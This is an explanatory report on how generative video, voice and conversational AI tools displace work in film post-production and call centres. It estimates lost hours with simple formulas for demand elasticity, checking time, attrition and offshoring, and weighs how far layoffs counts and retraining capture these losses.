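# Job losses from generative video and voice tools in film, post-production and call centres, and how far retraining can make up for them

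## How does a tool that saves working hours turn into lost jobs?

Generative AI tools learn patterns from large collections of text, pictures, video or recorded speech and then produce new material of the same kind. The newer ones can alter filmed images, make video clips from a written description, copy a particular person's voice and hold a telephone conversation. People are paid to do each of these kinds of work. Film crews shoot pictures, and artists and editors rework them in post-production (editing, effects, colour, sound and dubbing, all done after shooting). Voice performers record dialogue and narration. Call-centre agents answer customers' questions and complaints. Roughly 3 million people do this job in the United States, according to the Associated Press article *AI shakes up the call center industry* (2025).

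Employers and governments often propose retraining as the remedy for job losses caused by these tools. Retraining means teaching a worker the skills for a different job, while redeployment means moving a worker to other work within the same company. The main US federal law that funds job training is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). Researchers test whether training works by assigning applicants to it at random or by comparing trainees with similar people who did not train, which is called a matched comparison.

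The number of lost jobs that retraining has to make up for does not follow directly from the hours a tool saves. A tool that halves the time a task takes can shrink an occupation, leave it the same size or make it grow. The result depends on how much of the job the task makes up, how much time people spend checking the tool's work, whether customers buy more when the price drops, and how employers hire.

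### An effects shot and a customer call

Visual effects (VFX) are parts of a filmed image that are created or altered digitally. Suppose a film needs a five-second shot of an actor at the rim of a volcano, and the crew films her in a studio. The *VFX industry career map* (2025), from the British screen-industry training body ScreenSkills, lists the jobs involved in making such a shot.

Before the shoot, a producer at an effects company writes a bid for the work and a concept artist draws the volcano. A previsualisation artist turns the drawings into a rough moving version so that the director can plan around scenery that won't be there on set. During filming, a data capture technician photographs the floor and records the lens, focal length and camera positions. The footage then goes to the effects company, where a matchmove artist recreates the camera's movement on a computer so that the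 volcano doesn't slide about behind the actor. A prep artist paints out the microphone, dust and scratches. A roto artist separates the actor from the studio floor by outlining her body, hair and hands in every frame, which is called rotoscoping. At the usual 24 frames a second, a five-second shot has 120 frames to outline.

Meanwhile, other artists build the volcano. A modelling artist makes its shape as a plain grey object, a texture artist paints rock onto it, an effects technical director writes the code behind the smoke and lava, and a lighting artist matches the light on the rock to the light on the set. A compositor combines all of this into one image. The compositing supervisor checks it, the director sends notes, and the artists revise the shot. Large companies give each step to a specialist, while small ones employ generalists who do several. ScreenSkills lists roto, prep and matchmove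 as entry-level jobs, so many artists start on some of the most repetitive steps.

The contracts matter as much as the steps. IATSE (2023), the union that represents most American film crews, surveyed effects workers in late 2022 and split them by employer. The film production company employs client-side workers, who plan the effects, hire the companies that make them and stay until the film is complete. Vendor-side artists work for those effects companies, which bid against each other, either shot by shot or at a flat price for all of a film's effects. Some vendor-side artists are long-term staff, while others are freelancers, as client-side workers usually are. Companies hire freelancers for some months and let them go when the show ends, and client-side workers typically expect weeks or months without work each year. The survey's percentages deserve some caution because respondents volunteered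 and the union wanted to organise them, but its account of who hires whom is less open to bias. In 2022 effects crews worked without the union contracts that covered the rest of a film set, and *The limits of disruption* (Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, 2026) still describes the sector as largely non-union.

Fewer people handle a customer call. Callers first reach an automated menu ("press one for sales") and often identify themselves to it before they queue for an agent, according to a course description from the Technion, an Israeli university. AP reports that many callers press zero hoping to reach a person, then wait on hold and change departments because they landed in the wrong one. The agent looks up the account, works out what is wrong, fixes it or passes it on, and writes a note. Handle time is the number of minutes an agent spends on one contact, including the work after it.

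Some call-centre tools help human agents without replacing them. Agent assist software suggests replies, and related software finds the customer's record or writes the note. Other systems hold the conversation themselves, and their containment rate is the share of customer contacts they finish without a human.

Call-centre agents often work for an outsourcing firm rather than the company whose name they give to callers. These business process outsourcing (BPO) firms run call centres and office work for other companies, often in a lower-wage country. TTEC, whose staff AP interviewed, runs customer service lines in 22 countries for carmakers, banks and others. Its agents keep their jobs only as long as its clients keep sending calls.

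### Tasks, jobs and displacement

Economists use the task model to describe how machines affect work. A task is a piece of work with its own result, such as the outline of one actor in one shot or the note on one call, and a job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe two opposing forces on the demand for labour. Automation lowers it by moving tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect), while new tasks that people do better than machines raise it (the reinstatement effect). Automation also makes production cheaper, and the extra sales can raise demand for people in the remaining tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer from American industry data that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement sped up, reinstatement weakened and productivity rose less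 than before.

The displacement effect concerns tasks, while a worker is displaced when they lose paid work because a tool does it. Several steps can separate the two. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a tool could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a paper on how organisations divide work between people and AI, treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment as separate stages. A studio may own a rotoscoping tool and still give the work to a junior artist, because the tool fails on hair or a client's contract forbids it. Two junior artists told Narayan and colleagues that they were still rotoscoping all day, while senior people in the trade press described its automation as under way. The study rests on twelve interviews and 26 news articles, so it cannot measure how common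 that gap is, but it does show that work can stay the same even where exposure is high.

Exposure to a tool is also an uncertain guide to job losses because somebody has to judge what the tool made. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) divides each occupation into execution, which produces a first version, and evaluation, which decides whether that version is correct and fit for use. In its model, people keep some of the work because clients and courts still want a person to certify the result and answer for it. When human labour in execution falls by 10 per cent, total human labour falls by 7.5 per cent in one example occupation and by 5.7 per cent in another, where evaluation makes up more of the work.

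When an employer needs less labour, workers can lose out in several ways. The most visible is a layoff, in which the employer dismisses existing staff. In a hiring freeze, the employer doesn't replace staff who leave. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of California's creative industries, cites a video editor who said there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor because of the new tools. That post could have disappeared without anyone being dismissed. Freelancers can lose days of work or whole contracts. *Creative industry freelancers face perfect storm that risks sector's sustainability* (2025), from the British entertainment union Bectu, reports that 39 per cent of creative freelancers surveyed were out of work. The figure covers all causes, but it shows how much work can be lost without layoffs. An outsourcing firm can lose a contract when its client moves the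 calls to software, even though the client itself dismisses nobody. Pay can also fall while the job remains, for instance when a studio pays an artist a lower rate to repair generated images than to make images from scratch, or expects more shots in the same paid week.

Managers describe layoffs as the less common response. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders and found that 31 per cent had made or planned layoffs of frontline staff because of AI by early 2027, while 85 per cent were giving their agents more responsibilities.

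### The arithmetic of hours, prices and jobs

The labour that a product needs equals output times hours per unit. An effects company that delivers 100 shots at 50 hours each needs 5,000 hours. Now let a tool do a share s of the hours, and let people spend a fraction v of the saved hours on checking and repairing the result. Hours per unit then fall to this fraction of their old level:

r = 1 − s(1 − v)

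If the tool saves half the hours (s = 0.5) and checking its output uses up a fifth of the saving (v = 0.2), then r = 0.6, and a shot that took 50 hours takes 30. At v = 1 the tool saves nothing, and above 1 it adds work. The owner of an effects company told Otis College about a television production where the cost of having 15 artists repair AI output cancelled the savings.

If the company still delivers 100 shots, it now needs 3,000 hours, and 40 per cent of the work has disappeared. But cheaper shots may sell better. Demand elasticity, written e, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose that labour is the only cost, that the tool is free, that the company passes the whole saving on to its customers, and that e stays the same at every price. The price then falls to r times its old level, and sales rise to r^(−e) times theirs. Employment is output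 times hours per unit, so it changes by the ratio

r^(−e) × r = r^(1 − e)

With r = 0.6 and e = 0.5, the company sells 129 shots and needs about 3,870 hours, 23 per cent fewer than before. With e = 1, it sells 167 shots and needs 5,000 hours, the same as before. With e = 1.5, it sells 215 shots and needs about 6,450 hours, 29 per cent more than before. The dividing line is 1 because at that elasticity customers spend the same total as before, and all of it goes on wages.

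The same labour-saving tool can create jobs in a market with large unmet demand and destroy them in a market that is nearly saturated. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used this to explain why factory employment rose for decades and then collapsed while machines improved throughout. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. By the late twentieth century, people had most of the cloth they wanted. By Bessen's rough estimates, the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. American broadwoven cloth mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, a loss that foreign competition made worse.

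Elasticity matters only while people still do part of the work. If a tool does all of it, r is zero and growth in sales cannot bring any jobs back. Bessen found that complete automation had been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, the elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He expected partial automation to remain the rule for ten or twenty years after 2019 and left open what would happen after that.

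*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates the harsher case, a labour market in which AI systems apply for positions alongside people. The outcome again depends on elasticity, but an elasticity above 1 no longer prevents unemployment from rising. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points at 4 and by 0.3 points at 8. AI did about a third of the work in every case, but it filled new positions where firms could grow and positions that people held where they could not. In the low-elasticity runs, nearly 22 fewer people had work, and reduced hiring accounted for 13 of them, more than layoffs did. These results come from a simulation, which does not measure the actual elasticity in any industry.

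In practice, r is usually smaller than in the worked case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, puts the usual productivity gain at 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 per cent in most trials in real workplaces. If output per hour rises by 15 to 30 per cent, hours per unit fall by 13 to 23 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the worked case. These figures apply only to the tasks studied, which seldom make up a whole job.

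### Why film does not fit the simple formula

Film breaks each of the formula's conditions, and most of the breaks make the loss of work larger.

Labour is only part of the cost. IATSE notes that effects are generally the biggest line in a production's budget, but the rest of the budget covers the cast, sets, locations and other costs. Suppose, for illustration, that effects labour makes up a fifth of the price of a film. A 40 per cent cut in those hours then lowers the price by only 8 per cent. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the studio makes only 13 per cent more films, and effects work falls by 32 per cent, instead of rising by 29 per cent as in the simple formula. Effects jobs would hold steady only if the elasticity were about 6.

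The tool also costs money, in licences and computing time. If that cost equals a tenth of the old price of a shot, the price falls to 0.7 of its old level instead of 0.6. At an elasticity of 1, effects work then shrinks by 14 per cent.

Savings may never reach the viewer. Effects companies undercut each other to win contracts, so the studio that hires them probably collects much of the saving. A vendor that has already agreed a flat price keeps the saving until the next bid. However, a cinema ticket costs about the same whatever the film cost to make, and a streaming subscriber pays one monthly fee. Some savings do not even reach the employer. One video editor told Otis College that they keep quiet about using AI for fear of looking expendable.

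| What happens to the saving (r = 0.6) | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is the only cost, the tool is free and the price falls in full | −23% | 0% | +29% |
| As above, but the tool costs a tenth of the old price | −28% | −14% | +2% |
| As in the first row, but only half the saving reaches the price | −33% | −25% | −16% |
| Effects labour is a fifth of the price | −37% | −35% | −32% |
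| None of the saving reaches the price | −40% | −40% | −40% |

The figures in the table are changes in effects work. Studios could avoid the loss in the last row by spending what they save on more films or more ambitious ones. Christopher Nichols of Chaos, a company that makes rendering software, expects "fewer artists per project but more projects in general", as quoted by Narayan and colleagues. Chaos has an interest in that forecast, because it sells to the people who would make those projects. But if each project needs 40 per cent fewer artist hours, studios have to make two thirds more projects just to keep the same number of hours.

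Averages over a whole shot can hide what happens to one trade. An artist told Narayan and colleagues that AI gets about 75 per cent of the way through a rotoscoping job and that a talented artist can refine the rest. If that figure is right, checking uses up a fifth of the saving, and roto makes up a fifth of the hours in a shot, then roto hours fall by 60 per cent but total hours per shot fall by only 12 per cent. Under the simple formula with an elasticity of 1.5, sales of shots then rise by 21 per cent and total work on them by 7 per cent. Compositors and lighting artists get 21 per cent more work, while roto artists lose 52 per cent of theirs. Growth in the industry would help roto artists only if they could move into neighbouring jobs, and generalists in a small company are better placed to do that than specialists in a large one.

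When a tool removes unpaid overtime, film workers gain free time and lose no income. In the IATSE survey, 58 per cent of client-side workers and 39 per cent of vendor-side workers said they had worked hours for which their employer had not paid them properly. But several people told Otis College that supervisors used the time saved to set tighter deadlines and higher output targets. Higher output does not help employment if prices do not fall and pay does not rise.

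### What 40 per cent of calls means in hours

The hours saved are easier to calculate for call centres, because labour and output are both easy to count. A centre that handles 10,000 calls of 6 minutes each, for example, needs 1,000 agent hours. If an AI system finishes 40 per cent of the calls, the remaining 6,000 would take 600 hours at the same average length. But the system finishes mostly the easy calls, so the harder ones left over might average 7.5 minutes and take 750 hours. Agent hours would then fall by 25 per cent rather than 40.

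The average call handled by agents can get longer without any agent working more slowly. If the remaining calls always took 7.5 minutes, then the 4,000 calls that the system took over lasted only 3.75 minutes on average, or 250 hours in all. A company that multiplies its headcount by the share of calls the system handles therefore overstates how many posts it can remove. Whitehead (2026), in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*, reports the same pattern in South Africa's outsourcing sector, where AI takes the routine calls and leaves agents with problems that take longer.

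The cut shrinks a little more because some customers whom the system counts as finished will ring again. If one in ten of them does, and each needs 7.5 minutes with an agent, the remaining work rises to 800 hours and the cut drops to 20 per cent. Staffing also falls by a smaller proportion than the work, because calls arrive irregularly and a centre needs spare agents to keep the queue short. A common rule of thumb in queueing theory adds a reserve equal to the square root of the average number of agents on the phone. If that average falls from 20 to 15, a drop of 25 per cent, the number of agents the centre needs falls from between 24 and 25 to about 19, a drop of 23 per cent.

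People call because a bill is wrong or a parcel is late, and they rarely pay for the call, so making calls cheaper to handle does not bring in many more. Extra demand therefore replaces few of the hours saved. Companies might use the savings to open for longer or answer faster, but unless they do so on a large scale, the elasticity of demand is near zero and the call centre loses close to the full 25 per cent.

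### Why the loss can come quickly without layoffs

How fast those posts disappear depends on attrition, the share of staff who leave voluntarily each year, which is very high in call centres. AP cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that roughly half of all customer service agents leave after a year. *Contact Center Tech Keeps Improving. So Why do Agents Keep Leaving?* (2026), an article from the conference organiser Enterprise Connect, reports a survey by the industry body ICMI in which more than four in ten organisations had annual turnover above 50 per cent. It also quotes an estimate that turnover averages 40 to 45 per cent, with up to 60 per cent in the most stressful sectors. By comparison, 13 per cent of employees left voluntarily in 2025 across the companies that PwC (2026) benchmarks.

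Suppose the centre stops hiring and half the remaining staff leave each year at a steady rate. After t years the share of staff remaining is 0.5^t, which falls to 75 per cent when t is 0.415, or about five months. The centre has then made the whole 25 per cent cut without layoffs. At attrition of 40 to 45 per cent the same cut takes six or seven months. At PwC's 13 per cent it takes just over two years, and an employer in a hurry would probably turn to layoffs.

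Five months is a fairly low estimate. Some companies calculate turnover by dividing all departures in a year by average headcount, so a post that empties twice counts twice. On that measure, 50 per cent turnover implies about seven months. New recruits also tend to leave sooner than experienced staff, so departures slow when a centre stops hiring and has few recruits left. However, agents who handle only difficult calls may leave faster. The estimate is therefore accurate to within a few months, which is enough to show that a call centre can shrink by a quarter within a year by not replacing people who leave.

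Employers have a financial reason to cut jobs by not replacing agents who leave. Verint, which sells software to call centres, estimates that replacing one agent costs $20,000 in recruitment, training and lost output. A centre with 1,000 agents that leaves 250 posts empty avoids up to $5 million of these costs, whereas layoffs would bring severance pay and bad publicity.

Freelance work can shrink even faster, because every contract already has an end date. If an effects company stops renewing six-month freelance contracts whose end dates are evenly spread, a quarter of the freelancers are gone in about six weeks, compared with five months for the call centre and two years for a typical company. Real contracts follow the schedule of a show, so jobs disappear in steps. The team leaves when the film is complete, as it always would have, and the company hires a smaller one for the next film.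 An artist who is not rehired cannot easily tell whether a tool replaced her, the next film went to another company or nobody financed a film.

A count of layoffs therefore understates displacement in both industries. In the call-centre example, the count would be zero despite 250 lost posts, and in effects work it would leave out nearly every freelancer. When a call centre stops hiring, its current agents keep their jobs, and much of the loss falls on applicants who would have filled the vacancies. A retraining scheme that finds its students through dismissal notices will not reach these applicants, because they never worked there.

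## Which film and post-production tasks can generative tools do?

The formula for hours saved treats a shot as one block of work, but a tool that outlines an actor well may not help to light her. Otis College interviewed more than 20 people in post-production, effects, animation, motion graphics and software between late 2025 and early 2026, and none had seen AI replace a whole role. The effects artists whom Narayan and colleagues interviewed valued AI mainly for trying out ideas and for a few technical tasks. Netflix (2026) has since reported much wider use, telling shareholders in July 2026 that its creative partners had used generative AI in roughly 300 titles that year, mostly in post-production.

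### From storyboard to sound mix

Image generators can produce storyboards and concept art. Developers train them by adding random noise to captioned pictures and having the model learn to remove it. Given a new description, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until it has a picture that fits the words. A director can look at dozens of pictures of a volcano before a concept artist has drawn one. In TheWrap's *Inside Netflix’s Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX*, Jeff Shapiro, who runs Netflix's effects company Eyeline, says filmmakers now sometimes have too much choice.

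The generator produces a flat picture, though, and the modelling artist needs a 3D object. A studio owner in the Auckland study, whom Narayan and colleagues call Julian, said generated images had helped win initial approval, but his artists then had to rebuild everything in their usual modelling and texturing programs. This shortened the concept stage but lengthened the later ones. He found AI more useful for planning. When he was unsure whether to fake a background with flat images placed at different depths or build it fully in 3D, he used an AI model to compare the two before taking an artist off another shot.

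For rotoscoping, an artist marks the actor in one frame, and a network trained on pictures with hand-drawn outlines predicts which pixels belong to the actor and follows that region through the later frames. This is easy for a shoulder against a plain wall but hard for hair, motion blur and glass, where a single pixel can contain both the actor and the background and the compositor needs to know how much of each. People redraw these edges, which make up most of the quarter of the job that the tool leaves undone. With CopyCat, a tool in the compositing program Nuke, the artist instead finishes a few frames by hand and trains a small network on them, which then treats the rest of the shot in the same way.

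To remove a wire from a shot, software searches for other frames where the wall behind the wire is visible and copies the wall from there. If no frame shows that part of the wall, a generative model generates a plausible patch. The artist then plays the shot back and looks for patches that shimmer, lose the film grain or slide against the wall when the camera moves.

Relighting is harder, because the software has to work out the shape of the scene. A network estimates how far away each point is and which way each surface faces, and the program recalculates the picture under a lamp that was not on the set. Eyeline uses its own distance estimator, FlashDepth, which works on video in real time. Colour tools adjust one shot to match another in the edit. It is easy to see whether the shots match, but a person still has to choose the film's overall look. AI also speeds up rendering, the calculation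 of the final image from the digital scene. Tracing fewer rays of light is quicker but leaves grain, which denoising software removes. This mostly saves computer time, although artists can also try more versions.

Finished productions have used generated pictures for crowds and backgrounds. Netflix says the Indian title *Glory*, the Brazilian *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* and the American documentary series *The American Experiment* used generative tools for larger crowds, historical battles and establishing shots (wide views that show where a scene takes place). These shots suit the tools because they are often short and few viewers would notice a small inconsistency in the background, such as a change in a soldier's hat.

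People finish the work even here. Mohsen Mousavi, an Eyeline vice-president, told a conference in Turin that generative models can get 60 to 70 per cent of the way, but that in cinema the last 30 per cent is what matters. The Russian film site Фильм Про reported his remarks in *«Не просто жмём кнопки»* ("We don't just press buttons"). His estimate is close to the 75 per cent that an artist gave for rotoscoping, but neither figure was measured.

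In animation, software can estimate an actor's pose from video or clean up motion-capture recordings, in which cameras track markers on a performer's body. In one of the articles that Narayan and colleagues collected, an executive at the effects company Digital Domain listed this clean-up among the tasks that AI was starting to automate. Animators still correct sliding feet and bodies that seem weightless, and they decide what a movement should express. *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026) reports that Netflix was hiring for INKubator, a new studio meant to make animated shorts and specials with generative tools. The company said that its main animation studio would keep its traditional techniques. None of the three titles it named is an animated film.

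Someone, often an assistant editor, has to transcribe and label takes before an editor can choose between them. Speech recognition turns the dialogue into searchable text, and image recognition sorts the pictures. One editor told Otis College that they used AI for this work but kept every decision about the story. In October 2026 the editing program DaVinci Resolve gained AI assistants for scripting and repetitive tasks. Its product lead, Simon Hall, says that creative decisions remain with editors, though he has a commercial interest in reassuring them (Priestley, 2026, *How AI assistants are speeding up post production*).

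Sound tools can separate a voice from background noise such as traffic, and an engineer then listens for consonants the software has damaged. Other tools shorten or lengthen music to match a scene's new length by finding places where a cut or repeat will not be heard. AI has also altered actors' voices in released films, including *Emilia Pérez* and *The Brutalist*.

### Why checkable work goes first

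Otis College found that the tools were most reliable at rotoscoping, wire removal, footage logging, fitting music to length and image upscaling (raising the number of pixels). These tasks all take many hours, and people can check the results. One effects professional expected AI to take over "objectively clear tasks" and people to keep the tasks that reflect someone's style.

When the result is easy to check, v, the share of the saving lost to checking, stays small. In the earlier rotoscoping example v was 0.2, and the hours fell to 40 per cent of their old level. If v were 0.8, because an artist had to study every frame and redo many of them, the hours would fall only to 85 per cent. The tool does the same share of the work in both cases, but it saves four times as many hours in the first.

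Tasks with clear results also provide training material. Effects companies store many finished outlines and cleaned-up frames that serve as examples of right answers, while a director's notes come with no such examples. Maya, a freelance artist in the Auckland study, said that interpreting requests such as "Make it cooler but warmer" was half her job.

Otis College goes further and argues that even better models will need supervision, because generative models produce what is common in their training data, while a film needs one particular image. This argument holds for a model given only a written description. But a model can also be given the filmed shot, an outline, a depth map and a reference picture of the character, each of which rules out many wrong images. Otis College itself expects the time lost to supervision, which it calls an "automation tax", to keep falling. It is therefore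 likely that people will still check the output but spend less time doing so.

### What keeps generated footage out of finished films

Effects artists' most precise complaint is that generative tools give them too little control. A compositor builds a shot from layers and can thin the smoke without touching the sky, but a generated clip has no layers. One artist told Narayan and colleagues that if the sky is good and the middle distance is wrong, you have to regenerate everything and hope, which he compared to Russian roulette.

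Generating a whole shot at once takes more attempts as the shot gets more complicated. Suppose a shot has k elements and the generator gets each one right in a fraction q of attempts, independently of the others. It gets them all right in a fraction q^k of attempts, so the artist needs 1/q^k attempts on average. With q = 0.8, a shot with five elements takes about three attempts and a shot with ten takes more than nine. An artist who works in layers can keep the ones that are already right, and so needs an average of 1/q attempts per layer, or 1.25, however many layers there are. Real errors are not independent, but complicated shots are still the hardest to get right. If the director then asks for thinner smoke, the artist can change that layer alone, while a shot generated whole may need a new round of attempts.

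Continuity between shots is a similar problem on a larger scale. Effects artists build one digital volcano and view it from every angle the scene needs. A video generator typically produces the frames of a short clip together but makes the next clip separately, so the volcano can change shape at the cut. An artist in the Auckland study described characters that drifted, lighting that did not match and edges that jittered when he used generated images in a sequence. Reference pictures reduce the drift, but artists still have to compare the shots.

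Resolution matters more in a cinema than on a phone. A 4K cinema frame has about 8.8 million pixels and a high-definition frame about 2.1 million, so software that enlarges a high-definition clip to 4K has to generate more than three of every four pixels. This seems acceptable when the original is real footage, since Otis College's interviewees counted upscaling among the reliable uses. It is riskier when the original was itself generated by a model. A creative director in motion graphics complained to Otis College of serious resolution problems and of images that strayed from the reference.

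All of these limits can shift, because each depends on what a client will accept. The same interviewee quoted a boss as saying that at some point "you just have to say it's good enough". If clients accept lower quality, the tools can take over more of the work without improving.

Rights would limit the use of these tools even if the pictures improved. An effects company cannot tell which copyrighted images a public model learned from, so it cannot promise its client that a generated creature isn't derived from somebody else's. It also risks having its own designs end up in a later model's training data. Julian's company therefore bans putting clients' material or its own into public models. Freelancers can lose their next contract if they break a client's rule. Those in the Auckland study were just as careful, and one used open-source tools on her own computer. A studio may also be unable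 to stop others from copying a shot that a model made with little human input, because American copyright protects only human authorship.

Studios handle these risks with licences, closed systems and records of where the training data and images came from. Netflix wants filmmakers to declare early any generated element that audiences will see, according to Forrester's *Netflix Q3 2025 Earnings*. Eyeline rents commercial video models under company licences. Tools like CopyCat avoid some of these risks because they learn from the artist's own frames.

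Some employers avoid these tools for other reasons. An art director at a video game studio told Otis College that the studio used no AI because players were hostile to it. The director added that AI was not efficient enough at drawing 2D art.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

Both interview studies are small, and both describe tools that have since improved. Otis College interviewed more than 20 people, but some were software developers included for contrast, so the film evidence comes from fewer people. The Auckland study is based on twelve interviews and came out in July 2026, but the news articles it used date from January to June 2025.

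Selection bias is a bigger problem than sample size. People who have already left the industry are unlikely to turn up in interviews about how AI is used at work. Narayan and colleagues had trouble recruiting because many artists were so frustrated with conditions in the industry that they expected this to bias their answers. If the people hit hardest stayed away, the interviews would understate displacement.

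The finding that no whole role had gone does not rule out job losses, because an employer can cut a post even when a tool does only some of its tasks. The editor who no longer had a budget for an assistant was one of Otis College's own interviewees. A tool that logs and transcribes may do only part of an assistant's job, and the editor may do the rest.

Business surveys do not show which of these tasks generative tools can do either. US Census Bureau figures reproduced by Otis College show that 43 per cent of film and sound recording companies use AI, compared with 20 per cent of all American businesses. But the survey question covers any use anywhere in the business, and several production studios told Otis College that they used AI mainly for office work such as email and billing.

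### What Netflix bought, and what it says it saved

Studios' spending is a better guide to where they expect the tools to work. In March 2026 Netflix bought InterPositive, an AI company that the actor Ben Affleck had founded four years earlier. It had about a dozen employees, according to Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026). Netflix later put the price at $587 million, according to Davies's *'We do not want this. Humans are artists'* (2026).

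InterPositive's software adjusts colours, applies effects and reframes shots that a crew has already filmed. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck says his team filmed its own footage on a soundstage to train the model to handle ordinary production problems such as missing shots, wrong lighting and backgrounds that need replacing. The data sets were deliberately small and covered filming techniques, not actors' performances.

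This design avoids several of the obstacles. The company shot the footage itself, so it knows where the training data came from, and the tool starts from a real shot, so the actor and most of the picture are already there. Eyeline works in a similar way. Mousavi described changing the location, the crowd, the light and even the camera position after the actor has finished the scene. Such tools threaten a wider group of workers than rotoscoping software does. If an editor can repair the light or create a missing angle, the production no longer has to bring back the crew for a reshoot, and camera assistants, electricians and make-up artists lose those days of work.

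Netflix has reported large savings from generative tools. In 2025 it disclosed that the Argentine series *El Eternauta* contained a generated building collapse. Kevin Baillie of Eyeline told TheWrap that ordinary effects would have cost about ten times as much, and Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said the sequence was finished ten times faster. In July 2026 Sarandos said that 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment* had taken half the time and half the money (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*).

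These figures come from a company that uses such tools in its own effects business and was speaking to investors and the press. It has not published hours, wages or computing costs for either production, and its comparison relies on an estimate of what another method would have cost. It has not said which models it used, and Baillie told TheWrap only that Eyeline had tested most of the "three big ones". Sarandos based an earlier claim of savings on an even looser comparison, between the artificial de-ageing of actors in *Pedro Páramo* and that in *The Irishman*, a film from several years before.

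Even if the figures are right, they do not directly measure lost work. The *El Eternauta* team had ten days left and no money for the sequence. Sarandos said that many productions would have dropped such shots if AI had not made them affordable, and in those cases no effects artist lost work. If the shot would have gone ahead anyway, people outside the effects department may lose work. For example, a generated battle in a documentary can also replace the work of extras, costume staff and a camera crew.

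The savings could also pay for new work, and Sarandos expects Netflix to put them into more programmes. The company's spending on content is due to rise by about 10 per cent in 2026, but Gerut notes that live events account for some of the increase. If Netflix spends the savings from a crowd scene on a boxing match, the new jobs go to a broadcast crew rather than to effects artists. Sarandos said in July that it was still "early days" for InterPositive, so the purchase is evidence only of the savings Netflix expects from the software.

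### Rotoscoping studios in India

The tools are best at the tasks that effects companies have found easiest to send abroad. Rotoscoping, paint-out and matchmove take many hours and need little discussion with the director, and the client can check them on delivery. American and European companies have long sent this work to India, where wages are lower, and Indian studios now do much of the world's rotoscoping.

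This makes them far more exposed than a company that produces whole shots. In the earlier example, roto hours fell by 60 per cent but total hours on the shot fell by only 12 per cent. A studio that sells only rotoscoping loses 60 per cent of its hours on each shot. A studio that splits its hours evenly between roto and work the tool does not affect loses 30 per cent.

Low wages give Indian artists some protection against work moving back to London. If a tool cuts the hours to 40 per cent, then ignoring the cost of the tool, a London company saves money by bringing the work home only if its artists earn less than two and a half times as much as Indian artists who still work by hand. If the Indian studio buys the same tool, it stays cheaper as long as its wages are lower. So the first effect is probably fewer hours of work in India, with the remaining work still done there.

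That protection can fail if the tools improve enough, because coordinating work sent abroad also costs money. Suppose a job takes 20 hours by hand, London wages are five times Indian wages, and a London coordinator spends two hours packing, sending and checking each job. Those two hours cost as much as ten Indian hours. If the tool leaves eight hours of corrections, sending the job to India costs the equivalent of 18 Indian hours, while doing it in London costs 40. If it leaves two hours, sending the job costs 12 and doing it in London costs 10, so the client keeps the job in London. The two options cost the same at two and a half hours of corrections. By then the Indian studio has lost seven-eighths of its hours on the job, and it loses the rest at once if the tool improves further.

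Some Indian artists may gain from the same change. Scanline, the effects company that Netflix has merged into Eyeline, opened in Mumbai in 2022 and in Hyderabad in March 2025. Shapiro told TheWrap that it was hiring in India but did not say how many jobs there were. Scanline makes complete effects sequences for films and series, so a rotoscoping artist may have to learn compositing or lighting before working there.

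## Did AI cause the fall in film and television jobs?

Most of the recent fall in American film and television jobs came too early for AI to explain, though generative tools came into use in post-production while the jobs were disappearing. Otis College found that employment in California's film, television and sound industry fell by 29.6 per cent between late 2022 and 2025. The fall began at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, but the college concluded that AI was not responsible. Its tests could miss a smaller effect, however, and its data end in 2025, before Netflix reported using the tools on hundreds of titles.

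### How large the fall is

Otis College counted 734,000 jobs in California's creative industries in 2025, of which 19 per cent, or about 139,000, were in film, television and sound. A fall of 29.6 per cent to that level means a loss of roughly 59,000 jobs. In Los Angeles County, which has most of the state's film work, film and television companies had an average of 92,454 people on their payrolls in 2025, 36.3 per cent below the 2022 peak and 21.3 per cent below 2019. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) takes these payroll figures from a report by the county and the consultancy CVL Economics.

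Filming fell even faster. FilmLA, the non-profit that coordinates film permits in the area, counted 36,792 days of shooting on location in 2022 and 19,694 in 2025, a drop of 46 per cent. The decline continued in 2026, with 4,711 shoot days in the second quarter, 12.7 per cent fewer than a year earlier (MyNewsLA, *Film, Television Projects Falter but Tax Credits Bring in New Work*, 2026). The third quarter had 4,171, down 4.8 per cent from a year earlier and nearly 29 per cent below the five-year average (Fuster, *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, 2026).

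National statistics count film jobs in the information sector, along with those in music, publishing, telecoms and data processing. Axios reports that this sector lost 23,000 jobs in August 2026 and had shrunk by 370,000 jobs, or about 12 per cent, since its 2022 peak. Film and sound recording account for roughly a third of that loss, or some 120,000 jobs. They lost 3,600 in June 2026 alone (Manfredi, 2026, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*). The economy as a whole was still adding jobs (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*).

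All of these job counts cover only people on a payroll, so they leave out self-employed freelancers, who do much of the work in effects and editing.

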